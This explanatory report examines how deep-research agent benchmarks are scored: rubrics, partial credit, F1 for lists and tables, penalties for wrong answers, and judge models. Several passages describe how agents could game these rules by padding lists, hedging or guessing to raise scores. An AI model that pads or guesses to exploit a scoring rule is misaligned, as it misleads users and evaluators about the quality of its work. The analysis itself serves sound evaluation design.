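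People can reasonably disagree about how strictly to score some answers. A person who reviewed 15 of the benchmark's rubrics agreed with all of them overall, but suggested minor changes to how strictly two of them gave partial credit. Budgets are also difficult. If the limit is $600, an otherwise perfect answer scores zero whether it goes over by one dollar or a thousand. A user who has exactly $600 might agree with this, but one who picked $600 as a round number wouldn't.

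*Mind2Web 2* makes an exception to its own principle for sources. When a statement can reasonably be expected to have a link, the check on that link must be critical, even though an answer without one might still help. In a fellowship task, OpenAI's Operator opened the correct page but gave a link that differed from the real one by a few words. A user could probably have found the page anyway. The rule is meant to discourage made-up claims, and there is a good argument for it, since a user can't easily tell a correct statement with a broken link from an invented one. But it means a low score can reflect poor citation as well as poor research.

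An evaluator who finds a gate too harsh can replace it with a multiplier, as *DailyReport* does for following instructions, so that an answer that half fails loses half the credit. A multiplier for the budget might fall gradually from 1 at the limit to 0 at 20% over. This removes the sudden drop at the limit, but the evaluator then has to justify the 20% figure.

### Criteria that are half met

These rules all assume the grader has already decided whether an answer meets each criterion. When an answer only partly meets one, the grader may be able to give partial credit. FutureSearch gives a third of a mark. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues give half a mark, and they also tested scoring without the middle grade by counting every "partially satisfied" verdict as "not satisfied".

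| Agent | Three grades (1, 0.5, 0) | Two grades (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 |

When half-met criteria no longer earned half marks, every agent's score fell, but the ranking stayed the same and the gaps between neighbouring agents widened slightly. Each half-met criterion lost half its weight, so Gemini's fall of 0.062 means that these criteria carried about 12% of the available weight, after subtracting half-met faults. For Perplexity, the figure was about 16%.

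Removing half marks can also raise a score, because the rubrics subtract points for faults. In Sharma and colleagues' example, an answer about social media fully meets a criterion worth 5 points, misses one worth 3, and partly commits a fault worth −4 because it makes sweeping statements without citations. With three grades, the answer loses 2 points for the partial fault and scores 3 out of 8. With two grades, the partial fault is ignored and the answer scores 5. An evaluator who wants two-grade scoring to be strict throughout would need to count partial faults as full ones.

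The main argument against half marks is that graders disagree about them. Sharma and colleagues had nine people grade the criteria for 303 responses and compared their verdicts with those of three judge models. Agreement, measured by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each grade), was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grades, including half marks, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell agents apart.

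The gain of nearly 20 points makes half marks look worse than they are, because merging "partly met" with "not met" raises agreement automatically. If a person says "partly met" and the judge says "not met", the same two verdicts count as a disagreement before the merge and an agreement after it. Here are invented verdicts on 100 criteria.

| | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
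| Person: met | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Person: partly met | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Person: not met | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The F1 scores are 0.85 for "met", 0.39 for "partly met" and 0.63 for "not met", which average 0.62. If "partly met" and "not met" are merged, the combined grade has an F1 of 0.78 and the average rises to 0.81. This increase is about as large as the gain Sharma and colleagues found, even though the verdicts are unchanged.

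Merging "partly met" with "not met" doesn't make the scores more accurate. In this example, the person and the judge differ by an average of 0.165 of a mark per criterion with half marks and 0.18 without them. Merging removes the half-mark disagreements between "partly met" and "not met", but it doubles those between "met" and "partly met" to a whole mark. Macro-F1 doesn't capture this because it treats all disagreements between grades as equally serious.

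Agreement by chance is also more likely with two grades than with three. A judge that assigned grades at random, in the same proportions as the human graders, would have a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Sharma and colleagues' results average 0.73 and 0.55. A rough correction is to rescale each result so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, as kappa does, which gives about 0.46 and 0.32. Agreement is still higher with two grades, but part of the remaining difference comes from merging grades. To find out how much harm half marks do, the evaluator would need to compare people's and judge models' final scores under each scheme, as well as their agreement on single criteria.

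Sharma and colleagues make a fairly good case for using two grades to rank agents. Using two grades didn't change the ranking, and yes-or-no verdicts are simpler to check. But three agents are too few to show that the ranking would never change, particularly if the agents' scores were closer.

### More grades or smaller criteria

Some evaluators go in the other direction and use more grades. For *DeepRubric*, Zhu and colleagues have a judge model grade each criterion from 0 to 4, then divide by 4 and take the weighted average. The instructions define the grades as follows:

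- 4 means that the answer covers all essential components explicitly and correctly.
- 3 means that it has minor omissions or ambiguities.
- 2 means that one or more essential parts are missing.
- 1 means that what it offers is mostly generic, weak or poorly connected.
- 0 means that the required content is missing or incorrect.

The extra grades can distinguish a nearly complete answer from one that barely addresses the criterion, where a three-grade scale might give both 0.5. But the boundaries are hard to apply consistently. An answer that leaves out one of two essential parts fits the description of a 2, but could also get a 0 if the grader considers the missing part to be the required content. Zhu and colleagues use the scores as a training reward. As long as better reports usually score higher, small errors matter less there than they would in a published comparison of agents.

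Splitting a criterion into smaller ones is often a better way to give partial credit. Suppose a criterion requires separate estimates of how many people pay for ChatGPT Plus and ChatGPT Enterprise, and an answer gives a good estimate for Plus but none for Enterprise. With a separate criterion for each product, the answer would get credit for the Plus estimate and none for Enterprise.

| Method | Credit |
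|---|---|
| Two grades | 0 |
| Three grades, with a third of a mark for the middle one | 0.33 |
| Three grades, with half a mark for the middle one | 0.50 |
| Grades from 0 to 4, if the grader gives a 2 | 0.50 |
| Two criteria with equal weight | 0.50 |
| Two criteria, with Plus weighted four times as much as Enterprise | 0.80 |

With separate criteria, the score records which estimate is missing, and the evaluator can give Plus more weight because it has more users. The grader only has to answer yes or no to each criterion. Splitting works best for facts, such as the two estimates. Splitting "explains why the estimates differ" into yes-or-no checks may reward an answer that mentions the right points without connecting them. For a criterion like that, a middle grade with a clear example of what earns it is probably better.

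## How are lists, tables and estimates scored, and how are wrong or padded answers penalised?

Yes-or-no criteria suit reports, but many research questions ask for a number, a list or a table, which can be scored more directly. FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench, which runs on a frozen collection of web pages, has eight kinds of task, and Bosse and colleagues chose a scoring rule for each.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Example | Score |
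|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number | 18 | Total Class II recalls of medical devices in the US | 1 or 0 |
| Derive a number | 10 | Accounts of top-titled players that chess.com closed in 2024 | 1 or 0 |
| Find the original source | 11 | Origin of a claim about how many people click on phishing links | 1 or 0 |
| Find a dataset | 12 | Share offerings priced at $5 or more, by year since 1980 | Recall |
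| Gather evidence | 9 | Difficulty of the problems in a mathematics benchmark | Recall |
| List everything that fits a description | 10 | Working satellites hit in accidental high-speed collisions | F1 or recall |
| Compile a dataset | 7 | Software developer jobs in the US, 2019–2023 | F1 or recall |
| Judge a claim | 12 | Whether a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | Closeness to an analyst's probability |

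### Single numbers and probabilities

An agent scores 1 for finding a number if it gives the correct figure, supports it with an excerpt from a web page, and uses a source at least as reliable as the evaluators' own. Otherwise it scores 0. Some tasks that require the agent to derive the number accept any answer within a reasonable range.

Bosse and colleagues consider the lack of partial credit a limitation, which they hoped to overcome by including enough tasks. Each answer is marked only right or wrong, but the average can still distinguish an agent that finds 9 of the 18 numbers (0.50) from one that finds 10 (0.56).

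This rule works fairly well for looking up numbers, where being close doesn't mean much. An agent that reports last year's subscriber total has made the mistake the task was designed to catch, even if that total is within 2% of this year's. The rule is harder to defend for derived numbers. An agent that finds three of the four inputs on all ten tasks scores 0 on each, the same as an agent that never starts. Adding more tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't distinguish these two agents.

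For judging a claim, the agent gives a probability that the claim is true, and the score depends on how far this is from a human analyst's probability:

score = 1 − |agent − analyst| / max(analyst, 1 − analyst)

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's error to the largest error it could have made, so the worst possible answer scores 0. If the analyst's estimate is 80% and the agent's is 60%, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75.

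An agent that answers 50% to every question would never score below 0.5 under this formula, and the best average on the whole benchmark in 2025 was 0.51. This is one reason to follow Bosse and colleagues' warning against comparing scores between kinds of task. They also acknowledge that an agent with better judgement than the analysts could score lower than a worse agent that happened to agree with them.

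### Lists

Suppose again that 20 items fit a description. One agent returns 15 items, of which 12 are correct, and a second returns 60, of which 16 are correct.

| Returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 16 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The second agent has the higher recall, but a user would have to check 60 names to find the 16 good ones. F1 puts the first agent ahead. An easier way to calculate it is:

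F1 = 2 × correct items returned / (items returned + items on the true list)

This gives an F1 of 24/35 for the first agent and 32/80 for the second. Adding one more item raises the expected F1 if its chance of being correct is more than half of the current F1. The first agent should therefore add any candidate with a better than 34% chance of being correct, including some that are probably wrong. F1 still discourages wild guesses, but the lower an agent's F1, the less likely a guess has to be correct to raise the expected F1.

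For tasks scored by recall, Bosse and colleagues usually limit how many items the agent can return. A task about a company's current projects might allow 15 items and require the three most prominent ones. If the agent with 60 candidates could return only 15, picking at random would give it about 4 correct items and a recall of 0.20. If it could tell which candidates were correct, it could reach 0.75. The limit therefore makes recall depend on judgement as well as searching. But it doesn't penalise padding below the limit, so an agent with three good items should always add twelve more.

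The required list can be short, which helps when nobody knows the complete one. The evaluators only need to know the projects that any reasonable list of 15 would include. Bosse and colleagues say that choosing these projects is subjective.

F1 can underrate an agent when the reference list is incomplete. Suppose the evaluators know of 20 laboratory leaks but 25 have occurred. An agent returns 20 real leaks, including 15 that the evaluators know about. Its true F1 is 0.89, but the evaluators count the other five as errors and give it 0.75. Agents that are good at finding obscure cases are most likely to lose marks this way. *Table-as-Search* (2026) handles open-ended lists by asking for a fixed number of items, such as 30, and updating the reference table over time. When the table changes, evaluators have to rescore earlier agents before comparing them with new ones.

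*TaxoBench* (2026) shows recall and F1 moving in opposite directions. Its agents search for the papers that experts cited on a topic. OpenAI's o3 did best in the original test, with a recall of 20.9% and an F1 of 24.4%. In a later test with a neutral description of the topic, three newer agents reached a recall of up to 25.1%, but none had an F1 above 19.7%, because they gained recall mainly by listing more papers. Some of the extra papers may have been relevant ones that the experts didn't cite, but F1 penalises them in the same way as padding.

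Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, avoid much of this problem by asking only questions with a definite answer. Their 900 questions specify a date or a stable source, such as World Bank data for 2023, and three reviewers researched each answer independently. The main score is F1, but they also sort answers into four groups. The best system in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had these results:

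- 66% of its answers were fully correct.
- 10% contained every correct item and at least one wrong one.
- 14% contained some of the correct items but not all.
- 10% contained no correct items.

Its average F1 was 81.9%, about 16 points higher than its share of fully correct answers. Developers can use the groups to see which mistake to fix. An agent in the second group searched widely enough but didn't stop when it should have, while one in the third stopped too soon or chose badly.

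Gupta and colleagues describe answers in the second group as hedging. Asked who won the 1994 World Cup, an agent that answers "Brazil and Italy" has included the right team, but they treat the answer as a failure because the question asks for only one. When a question has several answers, padding lowers the score less. An agent that adds Pluto to the eight planets still gets an F1 of 0.94. Scores on the benchmark have since risen quickly, and in August 2026 the AI developer Apodex (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 at an F1 of 95.0%.

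### Tables

A table is a list with details for each item. One task in *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells.

The grading program first checks that the answer is a readable table with the right columns, and gives it zero if it isn't. It then matches the agent's rows to the reference rows by date and compares the other cells in each pair. Dates and tour names must match exactly, while a judge model checks whether two venue names refer to the same place. If the agent gets a date wrong, the row has no match, so the correct city and venue earn nothing.

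Wong and colleagues then calculate three scores. Item F1 counts each cell separately, row F1 counts a row as correct only if every cell is right, and the success rate counts only perfect tables. The differences between the scores depend on how the errors are spread. Here are three invented attempts at a table with ten rows and five columns.

| Mistake | Item F1 | Row F1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
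| One wrong cell in each of four rows | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Four wrong cells in the same row | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Two rows missing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |

Item F1 matters most to a user looking up single facts. Row F1 is the better guide for someone comparing universities or companies, because one wrong figure can spoil the comparison for that row.

In 2025 the choice of score also affected which system came first. A team of agents running Claude Sonnet 4 had the best item F1 of any system, 62.2%, but completed only 3.6% of tables. A team running o3 had an item F1 of 57.3% and completed 5.1%. Ten people working alone on two tables each had an item F1 of 82.4% and completed 20%. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested search agents running GPT-5.6 Luna on a sample of 100 tasks and found an average item F1 of 65.8%, only slightly above the best system's score from 2025, though a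 different model might do better.

The strict format rule excluded some capable systems from the evaluation. Wong and colleagues had planned to test specialised research products, but these often returned a long report with several tables instead of the single table the task required. A zero for such an answer would be a poor measure of the quality of the research.

None of the three scores shows whether an agent failed to find the right rows or found them but filled them in wrongly. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) adds a separate F1 for the columns that identify each row. If a user asks for the minimum grades at 16 universities, an agent that names all 16 but gets every grade wrong would score 1 on this measure and 0 on row F1.

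### Estimates with a margin of error

*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) specifies both the rows and the columns, so an agent gains nothing by adding rows. Each of the 100 tasks is a grid of eight companies or similar subjects and eight questions about them. Each of the 64 cells gets 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, and the task score is their average.

The default rule depends on what kind of reference answer the cell has.

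| Reference answer | Full credit | Half credit |
|---|---|---|
| A precise value | Within 10%, or within 2 percentage points if the value is a percentage | Right sign and direction, but outside the margin |
| A range | Covers at least 80% of the reference range and states a method | Covers 30–80%, or gives no method |
| Not available | Says so and gives a reason | A wide range with a stated method |

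Everything else scores 0. None of these default rules awards the 0.25, which the benchmark describes as credit for a marginally relevant attempt.

The half-credit rule for precise values doesn't limit how far off an answer can be. Read literally, it would give half a mark to an agent that answered 40 million when a company had sold 4 million cars. The nine models in the test averaged only 27%, so the judge model may have been stricter than the rule, although unanswered cells would also have lowered the scores.

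The rule for ranges has a similar gap. It measures how much of the reference range an answer covers, but not how much the answer includes outside it. For example, one cell is for the share of the carmaker BYD's operating profit that a European tariff puts at risk. The reference range is 6–9%, so an answer of 0–100% covers all of it. For this cell, Xie and colleagues also require the central estimate to be within two percentage points, which rules out such an answer. Another solution would be to divide the overlap by the whole span of the two ranges, which would give 0–100% a score of 0.03. Like F1 for lists, this penalises an answer for including too much as well as too little.

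The reference answer can also be wrong. In another published example, GPT-5.5 lost half a mark on BYD's gross profit per vehicle because, according to Xie and colleagues, it applied the profit margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan instead of the car division's 602 billion. But with their margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million vehicles, the method they call correct gives about 28,500 yuan, which is below their reference range of 35,000–42,000. The method they call a mistake gives about 36,800 yuan, which is inside the range. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, and under a rule that only compares numbers, the error would affect every agent's score.

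### When is "not found" the better answer?

A wrong figure can do more harm than a missing one, because the user may rely on it. Most of these scoring rules don't reflect this. In Deep Research Bench, an agent scores 0 whether it gives a wrong number or none, so guessing can't lower its score, except in a small group of tasks where no reliable figure exists and the agent should say so.

A penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *k*, and "not found" earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the agent's answer is right, answering has the higher expected score when:

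*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the agent should always answer. If the penalty *k* is 1, it should answer only when it's more than 50% sure, and if *k* is 4, only when it's more than 80% sure. Rubric weights work the same way. If a correct subscriber total has a weight of 5 and an incorrect one triggers a criterion weighted −4, the agent should give a total only when its chance of being right is above 4/9, or about 44%.

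How large the penalty should be depends on what the user will do with the answer. Someone looking for a starting point for further research may prefer a guess with a 40% chance of being right to no answer. For someone about to put the number in a contract, a penalty of 4 might be too low.

FrontierSearchBench, an internal test that Apodex describes in its report on the Apodex 1.1 model, penalises wrong claims on 41 tasks whose answers are sets, ordered lists or numerical summaries. The penalty is meant to discourage exhaustive guessing. A program breaks the agent's report into claims, a panel of judge models matches them with the reference answer, and a fixed rubric turns the matches into a task score between −1 and 1. The final score is the average task score multiplied by 100.

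| System | Tasks above zero | Tasks at zero | Tasks below zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apodex 1.1, team of agents | 88% | 10% | 2% | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 15% | 0% | 67.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 12% | 2% | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 15% | 0% | 61.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 60.1 |
| Apodex 1.1, single agent | 76% | 20% | 5% | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 20% | 5% | 54.9 |

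Only 7 of 287 attempts had negative totals. Penalties could still have lowered many of the positive scores, but the table doesn't show whether they did. Apodex's own system came first, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals about 0.7 of a mark on one of the 41 tasks.

Instead of penalising wrong answers, a scorer can reward an agent for saying that it can't find an answer. If "not found" earned half a mark and a wrong answer earned 0, the agent should again answer only when it's more than 50% sure. But the reward needs conditions, because an agent that always said "not found" would average 0.5, compared with 0 under a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

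*DeepWeb-Bench* rewards an agent for saying that information is unavailable only when that is true. One cell asks for the profit margin on an AI chip from Qualcomm, which doesn't publish it. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered 52.3%, citing a blog post, and scored 0. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40–55% with a method and got half a mark. Claude Opus 4.7 said that the figure wasn't available and got full marks. Saying this about a figure that is available scores 0, and the benchmark limits the number of unavailable cells in each task so that agents can't do well by giving up.

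The generous half marks elsewhere still favour guessing. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a figure exists, but thinks that if it does, its estimate has the right sign and a 50% chance of being within the margin. Giving the estimate would earn an average of 0.75 if the figure exists and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent should say "not available" only if it thinks there's more than a 43% chance that the figure doesn't exist.

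These calculations assume that the agent knows the scoring rule. Xie and colleagues don't reveal theirs to agents, but do tell them not to invent precision and to say when they can't verify a number. In a sample of 500 failed cells, unjustified precision still accounted for 38% of failures among the five weaker models and 22% among the four stronger ones.

An evaluator should also distinguish "I didn't find it" from "it doesn't exist", because only the second is a claim about the world. Gupta and colleagues count an agent's claim that no answer exists as fully incorrect if the question has a single answer. They also describe a question about airport punctuality where GPT-5 Pro found the right spreadsheet, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Gemini kept looking and found part of the list. Gemini deserved the higher score, but F1 gives GPT-5 Pro a 0 for stopping, the same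 score it would have given an invented list of airports.

### Penalties for specific mistakes

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues use negative criteria to penalise likely problems such as factual errors and off-topic tangents. These criteria only catch mistakes that someone predicted. For example, an agent that invents a price increase loses no marks under a criterion that penalises confusing ChatGPT's weekly users with its subscribers.

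*RubricAtlas*, the collection of rubrics for Chinese financial research, has 2,520 negative criteria, most of which penalise plausible substitutes for a required result. For example, an agent that compares a company with the industry average instead of named competitors gets zero for that result, even if it meets some of the other criteria. Wang and colleagues found that one judge model applied these penalties in only 1.0% of cases and another in 0.6%, so the penalties had little effect on the scores. Agents may rarely make these mistakes, or the judges may miss them.

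Checking each factual claim in a report, as *DailyReport* does, can catch errors that nobody predicted. It takes much more work, because the judge has to search for evidence on every claim.

### Do longer answers score higher?

If a rubric never deducts marks, an agent has a reason to write more, because each extra paragraph might meet another criterion. TREC's 2004 formula dealt with this by lowering the precision of answers that exceeded a length allowance. Most current research rubrics have no such allowance.

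Models that wrote longer answers tended to score slightly lower in *DeepWeb-Bench*, where the grid fixes what the agent has to provide. The correlation between average length and score was −0.24. GPT-5.5 wrote the least and scored highest, while MiniMax M2.7 wrote 2.6 times as much and scored nine points lower. But there are only nine models, and leaving out Kimi K2.6, which wrote little and came last, changes the correlation to −0.82. The comparison can't separate the effect of length from differences in model quality.

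Longer reports scored higher in *RubricAtlas*. Wang and colleagues found that doubling the length was associated with about 6 more points out of 100 from one judge and 4 from the other. The judges could be rewarding length itself, or longer reports could contain more of the required analysis.

Wang and colleagues altered 30 reports, written by three agents on ten tasks, and had both judges score them again. First they deleted every passage that answered a particular question. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that didn't share any of the deleted passages changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges rescored unaltered reports. This suggests the judges took points off for the missing analysis rather than marking down the whole report.

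They then made the reports 40% longer, either by adding text from an unrelated kind of research or by repeating paragraphs. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100, relative to a rescoring of the original report, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Added text | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Repeated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

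Neither kind of padding had a detectable effect. The grading method probably helped, because the judge first selects the passages that answer each question and then marks only those, so unrelated text should not affect the score. But with 30 reports, the test could rule out only effects of more than about 3 points. Many of the agents' scores are so close that gaining 2 points from padding could still move an agent up several places.

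Agents are also more likely to pad a report about an oil company with general remarks about oil prices or restated conclusions than with paragraphs about banks. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of padding, which would be harder for a judge to ignore because it is on the right subject. An evaluator could test it by having a model expand each report without adding facts or arguments, then checking whether the score rises.

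## How does a language model grade an answer against a rubric?

In most grading procedures, a judge model assesses the answer against each criterion and ordinary software calculates the score. Suppose an agent answers the ChatGPT question with "About 20 million people paid for ChatGPT in March, not counting company seats" and links to a news article. The judge first picks out the link and the claims, which here are the number of subscribers, the month and the exclusion of company seats. It matches these to the criteria, then judges the answer on each criterion and writes a short reason, such as "the article mentions weekly users but gives no subscriber total". The software then combines these judgments into a score using a fixed formula, such as a weighted average.

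Keeping the formula outside the model lets an evaluator change the weights later without generating new verdicts. The written reasons help people find mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch require them in their *Autorubric* software. But they warn that a model may make up its explanation after reaching the verdict, so a sensible reason doesn't replace human review.

### A program for each task

*Mind2Web 2* grades each task with a separate Python program, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini to extract and verify information. To extract, the model copies specified facts and links from the agent's answer, leaving a blank for anything missing. To verify, it receives one claim at a time and answers yes or no with its reasoning. It checks some claims against a stored answer and others against the text and a screenshot of the page the agent cited. It must answer no if that page is irrelevant or won't load.

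One published program grades a question about the history of Transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face. The agent must find the first commit (a saved change to the code) that added support for a model called LLaVA, and give its ID, date and authors, with a link to each author's profile on GitHub. The program works as follows:

1. It extracts the ID, the date and the source links, then extracts the authors in a separate call.
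2. It checks in ordinary code that the answer contains an ID and at least one source link.
3. It asks the verifier whether the ID matches the stored one, 44b5506, and whether the cited page shows it.
4. It checks that the answer gives the date as 7 December 2023.
5. It compares up to five names with a list of the five expected authors, and checks each profile link.

If the commit is wrong, the program skips the authors.

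Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted these programs and corrected them after trial runs. People then reviewed the code and tested each program on answers from six systems. The programs can still contain mistakes. The LLaVA program compares each name with the whole list but doesn't check for repeats, so an answer that named the same author five times, with a valid link, would pass all five author checks. A comment in the code also describes the profile link as "nice to have", but an answer gets no credit for an author without one, because the link is the only non-critical check on each author and the benchmark's scoring formula then gives that author zero.

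### Passage numbers

For *RubricAtlas*, Wang and colleagues grade every report with the same procedure, and the judge never opens a web page. The judge first assigns numbered blocks of the report to the rubric's analytical questions and returns only the block numbers. A program then retrieves the original text of those blocks, so the judge doesn't retype them and can't improve or invent a passage.

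In a second call, the judge reads the retrieved passages and decides each criterion. It must cite a block for every "yes" and give a reason for every "no", and it may not fill gaps from its own knowledge. For example, block 14 of a report on an oil producer might compare the producer's costs with those of two named rivals. If the judge assigns that block to the question about competitive strengths in the first call, it can cite the block in the second to support a "yes" on the criterion for naming competitors. If it overlooks the block in the first call, the report loses credit for the comparison.

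A wrong "no" is harder to catch than a wrong "yes" because a reviewer may have to search the whole report instead of just reading the cited block.

### Present, supported or true

A judge can check whether a statement is present in the report, whether the cited page supports it, and whether it is true. A statement can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, if a report repeats a blog's false claim that ChatGPT has 20 million subscribers and links to the blog, the statement is supported but false. If the report gives the correct figure but the link is broken, the statement is true but unsupported.

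*RubricAtlas*'s completeness score measures only whether content is present, so a report with invented cost figures could pass. Wang and colleagues also had two judge models look for ten kinds of flaw in the reports' arguments, but the judges rarely flagged the same problems. One judge flagged the sources behind 341 answers to analytical questions and the other flagged those behind 25, but both flagged only 8 of the same answers. Wang and colleagues therefore left these results out of the score.

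The judge needs the cited page to check whether it supports a claim. *DRBench* (2025), a test of research for businesses, gives the judge the five most relevant chunks of the cited document. This leaves less to read, but a sound claim fails if the search for relevant chunks misses the right one. *DRBench* also counts any finding without a citation as unfactual. *Mind2Web 2* supplies the page itself, truncated if it is very long. Its judge still missed some information in sections that a reader would have had to click to expand.

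Some claims need more than one web page to support them. For example, an agent might add the number of ChatGPT Plus subscribers from one article to the number of Enterprise users from another. For *Dr.Credit*, Zhu and colleagues check the sources for such a claim individually and then together. *Mind2Web 2* assumes that a single page can support each statement, and leaves out tasks where this isn't possible.

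A source can also support a claim only in part. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support. A report with six fully supported claims and four unsupported ones averages 0.2, and so does one with two fully supported claims and eight partly supported ones. The share with full support is 60% for the first report and 20% for the second, but a reader who wants to avoid unsupported claims might prefer the second, which has none.

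These checks catch many errors. *Mind2Web 2*'s annotators examined answers to 30 tasks and found an invalid link or an unsupported statement in 23% of those from OpenAI Deep Research and at least 50% of those from each of the four other systems they examined. But the benchmark doesn't check whether the cited page is correct. In one case, an agent cited two pages for a year, one giving 2016 and the other 2017, and the judge accepted 2016 because one supporting source is enough.

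To check whether a report's claims are true, the evaluator needs a verified answer or evidence from outside the report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) measures the share of cited claims supported by their sources and, separately, the share of all claims supported by outside evidence.

| | Present | Supported by the cited page | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (completeness) | yes | no | no |
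| *DRBench* | yes | yes | no |
| *Mind2Web 2* | yes | yes | only where the program stores the answer |
| *Beyond Single-shot Writing* | yes | yes | by searching for outside evidence |

Outside evidence can be wrong too, and looking for it on every claim takes many searches. *CompareDR* (2026) lets the judge request one narrow outside check per criterion, and only if the result could change its assessment. The judge must quote the passage in doubt and propose a search. It is instructed not to treat a link as proof of a claim or a missing source as disproof. This limits the number of searches but leaves most of the report's claims unchecked.

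### One criterion at a time or all together

*Autorubric* makes a separate call for each criterion and each judge, so a rubric with 34 criteria and three judges needs 102 calls. Rao and Callison-Burch do this to keep a judge's verdict on one criterion from affecting its verdicts on the others. Putting the whole rubric in one call is cheaper because the judge reads the report only once.

Evidence is mixed on whether grading several criteria in one call makes a judge model less accurate. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared verdicts from six judge models with people's. Grouping criteria made little difference for research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). For records of coding agents' work, which were about seven times as long, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call. *From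 Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that grouping lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Grouping also made the smaller of two judges more likely to pass a criterion, by an amount that depended on the criterion's position in the list.

A short report and a strong judge therefore make grouping safer. For long traces, narrow questions seem worth the extra cost. Bosse and colleagues used o3 to look for mistakes in agents' traces. When they asked it to list any issues in a whole trace, it raised many false alarms and missed most of the real problems. Asking about one kind of mistake in one step at a time worked much better, but it cost more than running the agents.

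### Several judges

An evaluator can also ask several judges and take a vote. *Autorubric* can pass a criterion when most judges, all judges or at least one judge marks it as met, and it can also give some judges' votes more weight. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time when they all make the same errors.

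Real judges share some, but not all, of their errors. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models had 16% of their errors in common on research reports. By a rough calculation, models this accurate would share about 4% if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much more overlap on student answers, essays and chatbot replies. They compared ordinary judge models with Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities for the permitted verdicts and gives no reasons. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

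Weak judges can also make a panel less accurate than its best member. In a test of *Autorubric* on chatbot conversations, a vote among three different models matched 57.1% of the reference labels, while the best of the three matched 60.4% alone. Asking one model repeatedly removes some random variation, but Peng and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after three to five votes and was modest for research reports.

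### Criteria that the judge can't assess

Sometimes the judge doesn't have enough information for either verdict. *Autorubric* lets it answer "cannot assess", and the evaluator chooses in advance whether to skip the criterion, score it zero, give partial credit or count it as a failure. Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 6 points and fails criteria worth 2, and the judge can't assess criteria worth another 2. Skipping the last group gives 6/8, or 0.75, while scoring it zero gives 6/10, or 0.60.

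Skipping a criterion is fair when the rubric is at fault, but skipping one because nobody can open the page the agent cited rewards the agent for an answer that can't be checked. *Mind2Web 2* avoids this by treating an inaccessible page as no support, though this may penalise an agent when a website is temporarily down.

Some criteria can't be assessed because they don't specify a date. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria they collected from existing benchmarks as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information with no date or source to compare it with.

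### Answers that change with time

*Mind2Web 2* lets agents search the live web and saves the pages they cite before grading. If a sofa's price changes the following week, the judge still checks the answer against the price from when the agent answered. When a website blocks the saving program, a person opens the page and saves it by hand. Saving pages works for prices that last a few days but not for exchange rates, so the benchmark excludes questions whose answers change constantly.

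The saved pages keep the grading stable, but the web that agents search changes between tests. An agent tested a year later may find an article that answers the whole question, or find that a useful page is gone. Either can change its score regardless of its ability. The rubric also needs a separate check on the date, because a page from last year will support last year's subscriber total.

FutureSearch's RetroSearch limits agents to saved copies of web pages. Before the test, Bosse and colleagues collected a large set of pages for each task, typically about 10,000 for judging a claim and 111,000 for gathering evidence. When an agent searches, RetroSearch runs the query on Google and removes any result that has no saved copy in its own collection or in public web archives. A model writes new snippets from the saved text, and the agent receives the results in Google's usual format. The order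 still comes from the live search, so a little current information may leak through.

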